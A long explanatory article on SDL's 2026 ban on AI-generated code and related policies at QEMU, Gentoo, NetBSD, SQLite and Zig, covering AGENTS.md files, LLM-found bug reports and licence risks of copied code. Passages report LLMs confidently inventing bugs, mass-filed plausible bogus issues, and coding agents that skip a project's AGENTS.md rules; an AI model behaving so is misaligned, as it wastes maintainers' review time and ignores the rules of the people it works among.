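# SDL's ban on AI-generated code and the Vim forks that refuse it

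## How outside code enters an open-source project

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on under a public licence. Much of it grows through changes that strangers send in. Since 2024, some projects have refused changes written by a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text and code that writes new text or code on request. People in these disputes mostly call it AI. SDL, a code library that many games use, banned AI-written code in April 2026. In the weeks before, programmers who wanted a text editor free of such code had started two separate versions of Vim, EVi and Vim Classic, each from an old version that they believed predated AI-written code. Other projects accept AI-written code on conditions.

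AI-generated code is code that an LLM wrote, even if a person edited it afterwards. AI-assisted code is a broader category that includes any change whose author used an LLM for some part of the work, from finding the bug to writing the fix. A project can ban AI-generated code and still welcome reports of bugs found by an LLM.

### From a fix to a release

Suppose a program crashes whenever it opens an empty file, and a user who can program finds out why. She copies the project's repository (its code and a record of every past change) to her machine, adds the two missing lines, checks that the crash is gone, and records the change as a commit with a message explaining it. She usually does this in her own time. She then sends the commit to the project as a pull request, a proposed change that others can comment on and that a maintainer, someone with authority over what goes in, can accept or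 reject. In projects that work by email, she would instead post the change to a mailing list as a patch.

A reviewer then has to read the change. Automated tests can show that the program still builds and that what worked before still works, but they can't show that these two lines are the right fix. Perhaps the empty file should never have got that far, and the real fault is somewhere else. The reviewer has to work that out, may ask for a test or a different approach, and then has to read the second version too. Once satisfied, a maintainer merges the commit into the main line of the code. Most users get the fix only when a maintainer prepares and publishes the next release. From then on, the project is responsible for the two lines. If the change breaks something in three years, users will complain to the maintainers, and the contributor may be long gone.

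QEMU, which emulates a whole computer in software, documents these duties in unusual detail. Under its *Code provenance* rules, a reviewer who finds a patch acceptable replies with a "Reviewed-by" line, and anyone who has tested it adds "Tested-by". The maintainer who accepts the patch must also check the paperwork and sign, and each of these tasks takes someone an hour or an evening.

Only some open-source maintainers are paid to review outside code. QEMU is better off than most projects, according to Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, because many of its maintainers have jobs that allow them to look after the code, and around two-thirds of the code has someone able to review patches and sort bug reports. Paid maintainers focus mostly on the parts that companies use to run many customers' systems on one machine, where an attack would do the most harm. Volunteers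 look after the rest when they have time. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential bug reports concern undermaintained code, and Bennée expects that nobody will look at most of those. Until June 2026, security reports went to an email address that relied on a single volunteer. Many smaller projects have no paid maintainers, so all the work of handling a submission is unpaid.

Maintainers put up with the work of reviewing outsiders' patches partly because it is how they find their successors. Some people who arrive with one small fix stay, take on bigger jobs and end up reviewing other people's fixes. An hour spent explaining to a newcomer why her two-line patch is wrong can therefore be worthwhile, even if it is an inefficient way to get the code.

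### Licences, sign-offs and forks

Copyright in code belongs to whoever wrote it, or often to their employer, and by default nobody else may copy or change it. A licence is permission given in advance, to everybody, on stated conditions. Permissive licences set few conditions. Under the zlib licence, which SDL uses, a company can build the code into a closed-source commercial game, provided it doesn't misrepresent who wrote the original, marks altered source versions as altered and leaves the licence notice in the source. Copyleft licences, such as QEMU's, are stricter and require anyone who distributes a modified version to offer its source on the same terms.

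Most open-source projects don't own their code outright. They rely on permissions from their contributors, and they can't pass on a permission they never received. If a contributor pastes in a function from her employer's private product, the project has no licence to that function, and neither does anyone who copies the project afterwards. Removing the function may be easy the next day but very hard five years later, when other code depends on it.

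Hence the sign-off. QEMU requires every commit to carry a "Signed-off-by" line, by which the contributor accepts the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short standard declaration. She certifies one of three things:

- (a) she wrote the change, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence;
- (b) to the best of her knowledge, it builds on earlier work whose open-source licence lets her submit it;
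- (c) someone else who certified it gave it to her, and she has not altered it.

The sign-off system relies on trust. QEMU accepts pseudonyms, and the sign-off line doesn't prove where the code came from. But an honest contributor has to consider whether she can truthfully sign, and that mattered a great deal once LLMs arrived.

The same permissions make forks possible. A fork is a separate project started from a copy of another project's code, and the original is its upstream. (GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, also uses "fork" in a different sense, for the personal copy from which a contributor sends a pull request.) A fork's developers can take all of upstream's code and history, and can keep taking later commits as long as the licences stay compatible. They have to respect the original authors' conditions, like anyone else who uses the code.

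A fork can't take upstream's maintainers, who keep their knowledge of why the code looks the way it does, their private security reports and often the right to the name. A fork that declines upstream's newer code therefore has to handle new flaws itself. It can backport a fix, which means adapting it from the newer version to the older one, but as the two codebases diverge, the patches stop fitting and someone has to rework them by hand. And if an LLM wrote upstream's fix, a fork that exists to avoid such code can't copy it without breaking its own rule.

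### Cheap to write, slow to review

Contributors once generally had to read the surrounding code to write even a two-line patch that compiled, matched the project's style and came with a sensible explanation. Such a patch from a stranger was therefore some evidence of effort and understanding. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, writes that a polished submission to the main repository of the Rust programming language no longer indicates either, and that easier code-writing has worsened an existing shortage of reviewers. Coding agents are programs that let an LLM read a project, edit its files, run its tests and submit changes with little human help. They make a patch even weaker evidence, because the person who starts an agent need not read anything.

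As a hypothetical example, if a patch takes an evening to write and an hour to review, one reviewer can keep up with several contributors. If writing takes only five minutes and review still takes an hour, a single contributor can submit patches faster than the reviewer can check them. Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, a proposal to change QEMU's rules, argues that review may take even longer because the reviewer can no longer assume that the submitter thought through every line. This is a maintainer's judgement rather than a measurement, but there were already signs of the problem at QEMU in September 2025, when a developer in the thread *docs/code-provenance* described a growing number of submissions from people who seemed not to understand the code they had generated.

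Better models have so far changed this problem more than they have reduced it. By late 2026, LLMs are very good at finding bugs. Bennée dates a sharp rise in QEMU's bug reports to about March 2026, around the time LLMs became markedly better at diagnosing security flaws. Agents often provide much more than the report form requires. They usually supply a test case and a command to run it, and often add a long analysis of the cause. They can also write fixes, and Bennée advises people who have automated their bug searches to send a patch with the report.

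Bad reports have become harder to tell from good ones. One person filed 120 plausible-looking issues at QEMU within a few minutes. Another report used nearly 4,000 words and a purpose-built test program to show that QEMU shuts down if someone feeds it corrupted data while it is receiving a running system from another machine. Bennée couldn't tell whether this was a serious flaw, and thought it would take a specialist in that part of the code to decide.

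LLMs can also do some of the reading. QEMU's developers have experimented with using them to sort incoming reports and route each to the right person. This saves some effort, but a person still has to assess the problem and decide what to do. A project could leave that decision to an LLM too, if it were willing to ship code that no human on the project had understood. None of the maintainers quoted here proposes that, and until one does, review queues will grow as patches become easier to produce.

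### AGENTS.md

Projects have also begun writing instructions for coding agents. AGENTS.md is a plain text file that a project keeps in its repository for these agents to read. On the format's site, AGENTS.md, its promoters call it a "README for agents", after the README file that introduces a project to people. OpenAI released the format in August 2025 and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation that December, according to *AGENTS.md Specification*. More than 60,000 open-source projects use it. A typical file gives the commands that install the project's dependencies and run its tests, along with style preferences such as single quotation marks.

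An agent that supports the format looks for the file when it starts a task and treats the contents as standing instructions, as Codersera's *agents md complete guide 2026* describes. The agent's software gives the LLM this text along with the user's request. A large repository can hold several such files, and the one nearest to the code the agent is working on takes precedence.

The AGENTS.md format has no way to enforce its instructions. A project can write "do not submit code here" in the file, and SDL uses the file as part of its ban, but the instruction reaches only agents that look for it, and a user can tell her agent to disregard it. It works best against careless users who point an agent at a project without having read the rules. In May 2026 the QEMU developer Bennée proposed a more constructive use in *AI policy update, AGENTS.md and associated skills*, pairing the file with ready-made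 instructions for sorting bug reports and running QEMU's tests.

### The bans before SDL's

Gentoo, a version of Linux whose users traditionally build their programs from source, was early to restrict AI contributions. Górny, the Gentoo developer who had argued for the rule, announced that the council had voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid any contribution "created with the assistance of Natural Language Processing artificial intelligence tools". This covers AI-assisted work as well as AI-generated code. In the rule, the council cited copyright, ethical and quality concerns, and said it may revisit the ban for a tool that raises none of them. On quality, Górny argued that LLMs can help people who know what they are doing, but that not every contributor does, according to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*. His ethical objections included wasted energy and the treatment of IT workers.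 The rule covers only contributions to Gentoo, so under Gentoo's *AI policy* the distribution may still package programs whose own developers use AI. The ban was still on that page in April 2025, but it is less certain whether it holds in December 2026.

NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, followed in May 2024 with a narrower rule about licensing. Its developers already had to keep out "tainted" code, meaning code that they had not written themselves and whose licence might not permit its use. *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024) extends this rule to LLM output, which is "presumed to be tainted code" and needs prior written approval from core, the group that leads the project. The evidence that the rule is still in force is thin but fairly recent. By May 2026, a poster in the FreeBSD forum thread *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?* was quoting it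 as current and preparing to move to NetBSD because of it.

QEMU's ban, which Berrangé drafted and the project adopted in June 2025, was based on the sign-off. Contributors have to understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit, and QEMU considered that status ill-defined for LLM output. The project therefore found it unclear how anyone could truthfully certify clause (b) or (c), and it was unwilling to accept the risk. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging if none of its output ended up in the patch. The catalogue Open Source Says No confirmed that the ban was still in place on 12 October 2026.

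By then the project had been arguing over it for months. In May Bonzini had proposed allowing AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of at most 20 lines, arguing that projects accepting such code had met no serious legal trouble and that small pieces are easy to remove. Anything larger would need a maintainer's agreement beforehand. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, questioned that last rule. He said a maintainer could reasonably volunteer to take on the burden of review, but if the worry was that the whole project might someday have to remove tainted code, he asked why one maintainer should be able to waive the rule. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might judge a piece of code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was almost impossible. That is a fair answer for some code, though it lets one person judge a legal risk that everyone shares.

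QEMU dropped its full ban in December 2026. OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026) reports that contributors may now submit small amounts of AI-generated code if they mark it with an "AI-used-for:" label and take responsibility for it. The developers said that the tools had improved greatly, and that an LLM reviewing a patch can now offer a finished correction or a test that settles whether a bug is real. Only a person may send pull requests, open issues or write to the mailing list, and they may use AI only to tidy their prose, for instance by correcting the grammar. Large AI-generated changes are still not allowed, because the developers have not yet agreed on how to handle them.

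## SDL: a ban on AI-generated code

A game has to draw on the screen, play sound and read the keyboard, mouse and controller, and Windows, macOS and Linux each handle these jobs differently. SDL, short for Simple DirectMedia Layer, is a library, or code that other programs call, that hides these differences. A developer can write one instruction to open a window, and SDL turns it into whatever the player's system needs. Sam Lantinga created SDL and signs its README. In *Simple DirectMedia Layer (SDL) Version 2.0*, he lists video players, emulators, Valve's own games and many Humble Bundle games among the software that uses it.

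Valve, which runs the Steam game shop, pays SDL's main maintainer. SDL is also part of the Steam Runtime, as the Linux news site Phoronix notes, the set of libraries that Valve ships so that Linux games use the same versions on every machine. SDL therefore gets more paid work than most open-source projects, and Ryan C. Gordon, the long-standing maintainer who wrote its AI rules, never gave a shortage of reviewers as a reason for them.

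### Issue 15350

The ban grew out of issue 15350, an entry in SDL's public list of bugs and requests on GitHub. Published accounts of that discussion are poor. *SDL Bans AI-Generated Commits to Prevent Project "Contamination"* (2026) is an AI-written article on AI Minor News, whose operator doesn't guarantee its accuracy. According to the article, the rule goes back to traces of AI use found during code review in two earlier entries, 13277 and 12730. The article also lists ethical, environmental, copyright and health objections that developers raised to tools like Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant.

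If those numbers are right, SDL was slow to act. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so more than 2,000 others were opened between each case and issue 15350. During that time, the main SDL repository had no AGENTS.md, and its pull-request form had no warning about AI.

One programmer who discussed the issue online quoted a reply that SDL can't accept AI-generated code under the zlib licence because nobody knows where the code comes from. Copyright is the only one of the four kinds of objection that Gordon later wrote into the April rule.

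### Five commits in a week

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, Gordon (2026), in *policy*, made two changes and marked them as the fix for issue 15350. He first added a note in capital letters at the top of the pull-request form, telling contributors not to open a pull request if an AI agent "wrote or assisted in the writing of" their code. GitHub shows the note to the person filling in the form and hides it once the request is public. He also added an 11-line AGENTS.md, in which he wrote that SDL rejects pull requests with "any amount of code" from an LLM, from generative AI "or anything other than a human being".

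The next sentence of the file required contributors to disclose any AI-generated code they submitted, which is odd given that the project refused such code outright. Perhaps Gordon wanted disclosure so that he could close those requests faster. But a coding agent that read those lines could have concluded that it was allowed to submit AI-generated code as long as it disclosed it, which was the opposite of what he wanted.

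The words "anything other than a human being" caused a different problem, because programmers have used ordinary programs to generate code for decades. The source of SDL 2, the library's older major version, includes a script called "configure", which a tool named Autoconf generates from a shorter file. Taken literally, Gordon's first text would have stopped anyone from submitting a newly generated copy of the script.

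A day later Gordon replaced nearly all of this, crediting "excellent feedback". He removed the capital letters and added a checkbox that begins "I confirm that I am the author of this code". A contributor who ticks it also releases the code to SDL under the zlib licence and states that it contains nothing from other sources, including AI.

In the new AGENTS.md, Gordon explained the ban for the first time. He wrote that AI-generated code rests on "sources of unknown origins" and may be incompatible with the zlib licence, or may bring in conflicting terms if it includes code from other projects. He now allowed people to use AI to find problems, as long as humans write the solutions. He warned that AI often reports problems that don't exist, and asked anyone who finds a bug with AI to understand it and confirm it independently before reporting it.

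On 10 April SDL rejected AI-assisted code, at least where an AI had helped write it. On 11 April it narrowed the ban to AI-generated code and no longer prohibited much of the other AI assistance.

On 12 April Gordon defined "AI" in both AGENTS.md and the checkbox as a large language model "such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Grok, etc.", which excluded Autoconf and similar tools from the rule. Three days later he changed one word of AGENTS.md, so that AI "must not" rather than "may not" generate code for contributions, and thanked Sean Barrett for the stronger wording. "May not" can mean "might not", and programmers are used to technical standards in which "must not" marks an absolute prohibition.

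The fifth commit concerned Claude, Anthropic's LLM, whose coding agent looks for a file called CLAUDE.md. SDL already had one, but it contained only a friendly line asking Claude to read the instructions in AGENTS.md. Someone told the project that Claude would respond to this line by adding "look at AGENTS.md" to its to-do list instead of reading the file first. So on 16 April Gordon copied the full text of AGENTS.md into CLAUDE.md, as he explained in *CLAUDE.md* (2026). He plans to delete the copy if every agent eventually looks for AGENTS.md first.

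The rule also extends to the project's older code, since SDL 2 carries both files. SDL's *policy* records that developers copied at least the 12 April change to a second branch, a parallel line of the code.

### What the April text allows

A contributor clearly can't have an agent write her patch, and she can't paste in a function from ChatGPT, even if she tidies it up afterwards. She can use an editor that completes variable names from a fixed list, because that feature doesn't use an LLM.

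As a harder example, suppose a player's sound stops whenever she unplugs her headphones. She asks an LLM to look through SDL's audio code, and it points to a function that never switches to another output device. She confirms this with her own headphones and writes the fix herself. Gordon's text clearly permits all of this.

Now suppose that the LLM also printed a three-line fix, which she read before writing her own. If there is only one sensible way to fix the bug, her three lines will match the LLM's. She typed and understands them, but she may not have thought of them, and the April text doesn't settle whether she authored them. SQLite, a database library that many other programs include, is more explicit about a similar case. *sqlite AGENTS.md* (Willison, 2026) quotes its rules from that May. SQLite does not accept "agentic code", but it welcomes a patch that demonstrates a possible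 fix, as documentation. Its developers treat a good pull request as a proof of concept and then rewrite the change themselves. SDL has no such category, so a contributor who has seen an AI's fix must decide whether her version counts as her own.

SDL's policy permits AI review. Gordon allowed people to use AI to identify issues "with contributions to this project", which on a plain reading covers checking a pull request as well as searching the existing code. A contributor can ask an LLM what is wrong with her patch before sending it, and a maintainer can do the same when it arrives. If the LLM suggests a corrected line, the contributor can't paste it in, though she can still act on the criticism.

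Autocomplete is the most common unclear case. Many editors now use an LLM to suggest the rest of a line, or the next ten lines, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Gordon's definition names Copilot, which works this way, and sets no minimum size, so on a strict reading, accepting one suggestion breaks the rule. But the rewrite of 11 April dropped the phrase "any amount", and it's hard to believe that anyone at SDL would object to a closing bracket from Copilot. SDL's contributors have to guess whether small completions are allowed. Linebender, a group of graphics projects, calls them a grey area in its own policy.

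Linebender also asks contributors to disclose code that follows an outline, plan or architecture from an LLM, but SDL's rule doesn't. Someone could have an LLM design an entire feature, write all the code by hand, and still tick the box fairly honestly. This omission makes some sense if the concern is copied code, because copyright covers the text of a program much more than the idea behind it. It makes less sense if the concern is that contributors don't understand what they submit.

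It is unclear whether the ban covers documentation. SDL keeps much of its reference documentation as comments inside code files, and neither AGENTS.md nor the checkbox makes clear whether a comment counts as code.

Most people probably didn't notice that the checkbox also covers human-written code from other projects. SDL asks contributors to state that their contribution "does not contain code from other sources", with AI as one example. The checkbox has no equivalent of clause (b) in QEMU's sign-off, which lets contributors build on other people's open-source code. Someone who adapts a function from another zlib-licensed library can't truthfully tick it, even though the licence allows the reuse. Gordon probably didn't mean to forbid that, and a maintainer could always make an exception.

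The rule also applies only to new contributions. Gordon did not set out a procedure for checking or removing code that SDL had already accepted, or a penalty for a false declaration.

### Enforcement and reaction

The checkbox does little to enforce the ban on its own. GitHub treats it as ordinary text in the pull request's description, so by default a maintainer can merge a request with the box empty, and an agent can tick it as easily as a person can. GitHub also supplies the form only to people who open a pull request in the usual way, so a program that submits one through GitHub's API can leave the form out.

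Agents also don't always read the two instruction files first, as Claude's to-do list showed. Commenters mentioned an experiment in which someone asked ChatGPT for a pull request that would break SDL, and it never looked at AGENTS.md. A single trial proves little, and one commenter thought it a weak argument for a ban, but the result is consistent with the trouble over CLAUDE.md.

A GitHub setting that blocked AI tools would do more, at least against GitHub's own assistant, Copilot. But Butler (2026) wrote in February, in *Call for review*, a message to the developers of the mapping library GDAL, that GitHub did not seem willing to let repositories ban direct use of Copilot. GitHub sells Copilot, so it has a reason to hesitate.

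Programmers argued about SDL's decision online for several days, and the most common complaint was that nobody could enforce it. Skilled people would use an LLM, check the result carefully and keep quiet about it, and careless people wouldn't read the rule. Both predictions are plausible, but the rule can help even without a reliable way to detect AI-generated code. Some people who would have used an LLM will stop, or ask first, because the project has told them what it wants. A maintainer who receives an obviously generated patch can close it by pointing to the rule instead of arguing over the code line by line. If someone ticks the box and turns out to have lied, the maintainer also has a reason to refuse that person's later work.

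Others said that a project should judge a change by what it does, regardless of who or what wrote it. People usually replied that somebody has to review the change first, and that reviewing takes the most work.

The checkbox excludes code from any other source as well as from LLMs. This answers a better objection, which was that programmers have copied snippets from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow for years, so a concern about unknown origin shouldn't apply only to LLMs. Stack Overflow's licence would also be an obstacle, because it requires people who share adapted versions to use the same terms. One commenter searched SDL's source for references to Stack Overflow and found just one exact copy of an answer, whose author had separately released the code on freer terms. The search was quick, but it suggests that SDL's developers were careful about borrowed code before LLMs came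 along.

Some commenters expected someone to create a rival version of SDL that would accept AI-generated code and soon overtake the original. A commenter who called himself pro-AI replied that people say this after every such ban and that it never happens. Another claimed that anyone who can use AI properly doesn't need SDL, because an LLM can write the code for each system directly. Several people pointed out that such code would lack SDL's years of trial and error with real controllers, steering wheels and other devices, many of which don't behave as documented.

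### Does AI report bugs that do not exist?

Gordon's second reason in April was that AI will "frequently hallucinate issues that are not actually problems in practice". To hallucinate here means to state something false with confidence. He gave no figures or examples.

A couple of months earlier, many people would have agreed with him. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks. In a February 2026 keynote at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference in Brussels, he complained about the poor quality of LLM-generated security reports. Many of those that curl received were wrong, and other projects had the same problem.

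By April, Stenberg's experience had changed. In an article dated 9 April, included in LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* (2026), Daroc Alden reports that Stenberg was spending hours a day on LLM-generated security reports that were "really good". He found it hard to complain about reports of real flaws, though their number was also a problem. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, had noticed the same shift. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, said that the kernel's security team had brought in more maintainers to cope with the useful reports. Gordon wrote his warning two days after the article appeared.

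Alden also gives figures for CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of known security flaws. In March 2026 the catalogue gained 6,243 entries across all software, more than in any earlier month. The kernel accounted for 64 entries in January, 191 in February and 171 in March. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they don't show how many of the flaws an LLM found, and the kernel's count fell in March even though the overall total rose to its peak. The maintainers' statements are more persuasive, because they had been complaining about these reports very recently and, as Alden notes, probably had no financial reason to praise the tools.

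The way people find bugs with LLMs helps explain how the same method can produce many good reports and many bad ones. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described his method at a conference in March. He uses a short script that starts a fresh copy of Anthropic's coding agent for each file in a program. He tells each copy that it is playing a security game and should find a vulnerability, gives it the file as a hint, and asks it to write down the most serious flaw it finds. Older models needed much more guidance, but Claude Opus 4.6 could find real flaws this way.

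The script prompts an LLM to find a flaw in every file, even files that have none, so someone has to separate the real findings from the invented ones. Carlini's team had more than 500 potentially exploitable kernel crashes waiting for human review, because LLMs still sometimes confidently make things up. A researcher who checks the findings can send the kernel a good report, but a stranger who runs the same script on SDL and submits the unchecked output is sending Gordon guesses.

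SDL may also be an unusually bad place for this kind of search. Many of the flaws that people look for in curl or the kernel are memory errors, which a tester can often prove by writing an input that crashes the program. A lot of SDL's work involves a particular controller, graphics driver or version of Windows. An LLM can read the code and conclude that a value might overflow, but it can't plug in the controller to check whether it ever sends such a value. Gordon's phrase "problems in practice" suggests, but doesn't establish, that he had cases like this in mind. If he did, that would explain why his experience differed from Stenberg's.

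Later in 2026, other projects moved towards accepting AI-found bugs while asking for proof. Many of the reports reaching QEMU already came with a test case. In May, SQLite's rules, as Willison quotes them, allowed bug reports from agents if they "include a reproducible test case". This condition is stricter than Gordon's request for independent confirmation and easier to check, because a maintainer can run the test. Bad reports continued, and codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*, a survey that runs to mid-2026, still lists unverified vulnerability reports among the causes of new restrictions on contributors.

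So Gordon's claim was already out of date as a general description of what AI could do, though it may well have been accurate about what SDL received. His advice to confirm an AI-found bug before reporting it still holds, however good the model is, because the reporter can usually check it with less effort than the maintainer can.

### The sister libraries and a new reason

On 10 May 2026, Gordon added the April rule to *SDL_net* (2026), one of SDL's smaller companion libraries, which handles networking. Seven hours later he added it to another, *SDL_mixer* (2026), which combines sounds and music. Each library received the same 20 lines, a copy for Claude, and a checkbox with the library's own name in it. He didn't change the passage about hallucinated issues. Stenberg's change of mind had been public for a month by then.

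The next extension came on 3 September, when Gordon (2026) added a rule to *sdl2-compat*, the library that lets programs written for SDL 2 run on its successor, SDL 3. The 11-line AGENTS.md includes neither of the April reasons. Gordon wrote that people should not use generative AI "in any way" when contributing to SDL because "We want our code to be art." He acknowledged that some people find AI useful, "but we want to connect with you, not your computer".

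| | April text (SDL, SDL_net, SDL_mixer) | September text (sdl2-compat) |
|---|---|---|
| An LLM writes part of a patch | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An LLM finds a bug and a person fixes it | Allowed, after the person confirms the bug | Forbidden |
| An LLM reviews a person's patch | Allowed | Forbidden |
| An LLM writes the text of a bug report | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Systems covered | LLMs | All generative AI |
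| Reasons given | Unknown origin and licence; false reports | Code as art; contact with people |

The September text is broader than the April one, but its wording is less strict. In April Gordon had replaced "may not" with "must not", but in September he wrote "should not" and "please don't". In the technical standards that programmers know, "should not" allows exceptions for good reasons. Perhaps he wanted to sound friendlier, which would suit a text about wanting to meet people. The new wording reads as an appeal to contributors' good will, which may work as well as a command because the rule depends on their honesty anyway.

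The checkbox in sdl2-compat still covers only code. A contributor who finds a bug with an LLM and fixes it by hand can tick the box truthfully yet break the rule in AGENTS.md. If she never opens that file, which is mainly for coding agents, she may not learn that she broke the rule.

The scope of the September text is less certain. Gordon added it only to sdl2-compat in that commit, but he wrote about "contributing to SDL". The checkbox also refers to the SDL project, whereas in May he had used each library's own name. He may have copied the wording from a newer rule in the main library or described what he wanted for all the SDL libraries.

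The change of reasons matters more than the change of scope. Both April reasons depend on facts that could change. A court could settle the status of AI-generated code, or a vendor could train a model only on code with known and compatible licences. Models could stop inventing bugs, and by April they had already improved a great deal. Someone who disagreed with SDL on those grounds might eventually win the argument. Wanting to make something by hand with other people doesn't depend on such facts. Better models don't weaken that reason and might strengthen it, since the temptation to let the machine do the work grows as its output improves.

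The programming language Zig has a similarly broad rule. Willison reports that it bars LLMs from issues, pull requests and bug tracker comments, including for translation. People who don't write English well can instead post in their own language and leave readers to translate it however they like. The sdl2-compat text has no such provision. A Japanese programmer who writes her own fix and uses an LLM to put the explanation into English has used AI "in any way", and it's hard to see how she could contact the maintainers more easily without it.

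A ban this broad can also keep useful code out of a project. Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025, is a program for running JavaScript. Its developers maintain their own fork of Zig, where they made Bun compile four times faster. They said they didn't plan to offer the change to Zig, because of its ban on AI-generated code. Zig might have rejected it for other reasons even without the ban.

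sdl2-compat is more likely to lose help with checking code. Carlini hoped that programmers would eventually use LLMs to catch security flaws before code is merged, and the April text leaves contributors free to do that. Under the September text, contributors aren't supposed to ask an LLM whether a patch contains a memory error, even if they wrote every line themselves and would fix the error by hand.

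## Does AI-generated code endanger a project's licence?

In April, Gordon justified SDL's ban by saying that AI-generated code has unknown origins and may clash with the zlib licence. His worry was that an LLM might reproduce code that somebody else owns. SDL would then be giving away code it had no right to give, and the owner could sue. People often confuse this with a second problem, which is that an LLM might write new code that nobody owns because no human wrote it. The contributor would then have nothing to license to SDL, and nobody would have a copyright to sue over.

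How much either matters depends on what the licence requires. The zlib licence requires very little. Its three conditions are that people mark their changes, keep the licence notice in the source code, and don't falsely claim authorship. A studio that sells a game without its source code doesn't have to mention SDL, although the licence says that an acknowledgement would be appreciated.

### Code that somebody else owns

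Suppose a contributor asks an LLM for a function that converts sound from one sample rate to another. The LLM writes 60 lines, and she tests and submits them. She doesn't know that, apart from the variable names, they match a function in a music player whose author released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL is a copyleft licence, so its terms extend to the whole of any program derived from his code. An SDL maintainer merges the patch, the next release offers all of SDL under the zlib licence, and a studio builds that release into a closed-source game.

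SDL had no permission to offer those 60 lines on zlib terms, so its release infringes the author's copyright, and so does the game. Nobody meant any harm, but that is no defence in most countries, as the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that promotes open-source software, explains in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026). Infringement generally carries strict liability, which means a person can be liable without knowing about it or intending it. Liability usually falls on whoever distributes the copy, not on the company that made the LLM.

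If AI-generated code in SDL infringed someone's copyright, the rightholder could have a claim against the contributor, the people who publish SDL's releases, a studio that uses the library, and any Linux distribution that ships it. A rightholder who wanted money would probably start with the studio. The studio would struggle to recover the money from SDL's developers, because the zlib licence disclaims their liability for damage from using the software. GitHub, which hosts the code, is fairly safe because, after the US Supreme Court's ruling in Cox v. Sony, a rightholder who blames a host for its users' infringement has to prove intent, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026).

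A single GPL function doesn't automatically turn everything around it into GPL code, though some programmers fear it does. The function's author can demand damages and an end to the distribution, and he may settle for publication of the source, but the studio can also remove the function. SDL would have to remove it too, find someone who hasn't seen it to write a replacement, publish a new release and ask everyone who ships the old one to update. If the match were discovered late, the function would also be in games that studios no longer maintain. SDL could instead ask the author to release his 60 lines under the zlib licence as well, and he might agree.

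Permissively licensed code can cause the same problem. Attribution is one of the most common conditions in open-source licences, so a project can breach even a permissive licence if it includes a function that an LLM reproduced without the author's name and notice. This is easier to fix, since the project only has to restore the notice, but someone first has to find out where the function came from.

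A close match isn't always an infringement either. If there is only one sensible way to write a three-line function, probably nobody owns it, and copyright mostly leaves programmers free to imitate what a program does. The developer Brandon Thomas relied on this freedom when he reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to help recreate seven Adobe programs as open-source software. *Recreating Adobe*, by the legal scholar Guadamuz (2026), describes the project's claim to be a "clean-room" version, meaning one based on public specifications and the programs' behaviour, without copying Adobe's code.

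That claim is harder to make when the original is open source, because the LLM was probably trained on its code. The maintainers of chardet, a library that guesses how a text file encodes its characters, had an LLM rewrite it and then replaced its copyleft licence with the permissive MIT licence. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected. If he is right, a project could break somebody's licence by using an LLM's rewrite even though no person copied a line.

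### How often does it happen?

In *LiCoEval* (2024), Xu, Gao and colleagues tried to measure how often LLMs copy existing code. They had 14 models write functions, compared the results with open-source code, and counted only matches so close that they were unlikely to be coincidental. Even for the best-performing models, 0.88% to 2.01% of the generated code matched. Most models also failed to give accurate licence information, especially for copyleft code.

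If each function had a 1% chance of matching, independently of the others, a project that accepted 100 of them would have a 63% chance of containing at least one match (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). SDL's figure could be a good deal lower, because much of the code written for it has to fit its own internals and has no close counterpart elsewhere. The 2024 figures also come from models that are now two years old, and later models may copy less or may have memorised more.

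There is also no comparable figure for people. A commenter in LWN's *How to check copyright?* (2025) asked what proportion of human-written code is strikingly similar to existing open-source code, and pointed out that humans infringe by accident too. The commenter also asked why projects couldn't reuse the safeguards that lawyers had already approved for human contributors.

Those safeguards depend on what the contributor knows. Someone who pastes in her employer's code knows where it came from, so she would have to lie to sign QEMU's declaration, and most people don't like to lie. But someone who accepts 60 lines from an LLM can be honest and still not know that they came from a music player.

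In the United States, at least, a programmer who writes the same function as somebody else without having seen it hasn't infringed copyright, because they haven't copied anything. A contributor who used an LLM would have trouble making that defence if the other function was in the training data, since the rightholder could argue that the copying took place inside the model. Courts have yet to settle how far that argument goes.

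A contributor can reduce the risk by searching public code for distinctive lines before submitting them, and Copilot has a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code. Both methods find near-exact copies much more easily than reworked ones, and neither can find a match with code that was never public.

### Asahi Linux and leaked code

Asahi Linux, a project that makes Linux run on Apple's own chips, is particularly worried about code that was never public. Apple doesn't document much of that hardware, so the developers have to work out how it behaves. They already forbid contributors to use leaked documents or Apple's internal repair tools. The project's board argues that an LLM's training data may include confidential material from Apple or its suppliers, which the LLM could repeat to a contributor who asks the right question. The board adds that an LLM is more likely to copy when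 the subject is more specialised.

The board doesn't adequately support its conclusion that LLMs are likely to reproduce leaked Apple material. It starts from the claim that it is "not impossible" that LLM companies trained on such material, and it offers no example. Its point about specialised subjects is plausible, because an LLM that has seen only one driver for a certain chip has little else to draw on. But LLMs tend to memorise what they have seen many times, and a leaked manual would probably be rare in the training data.

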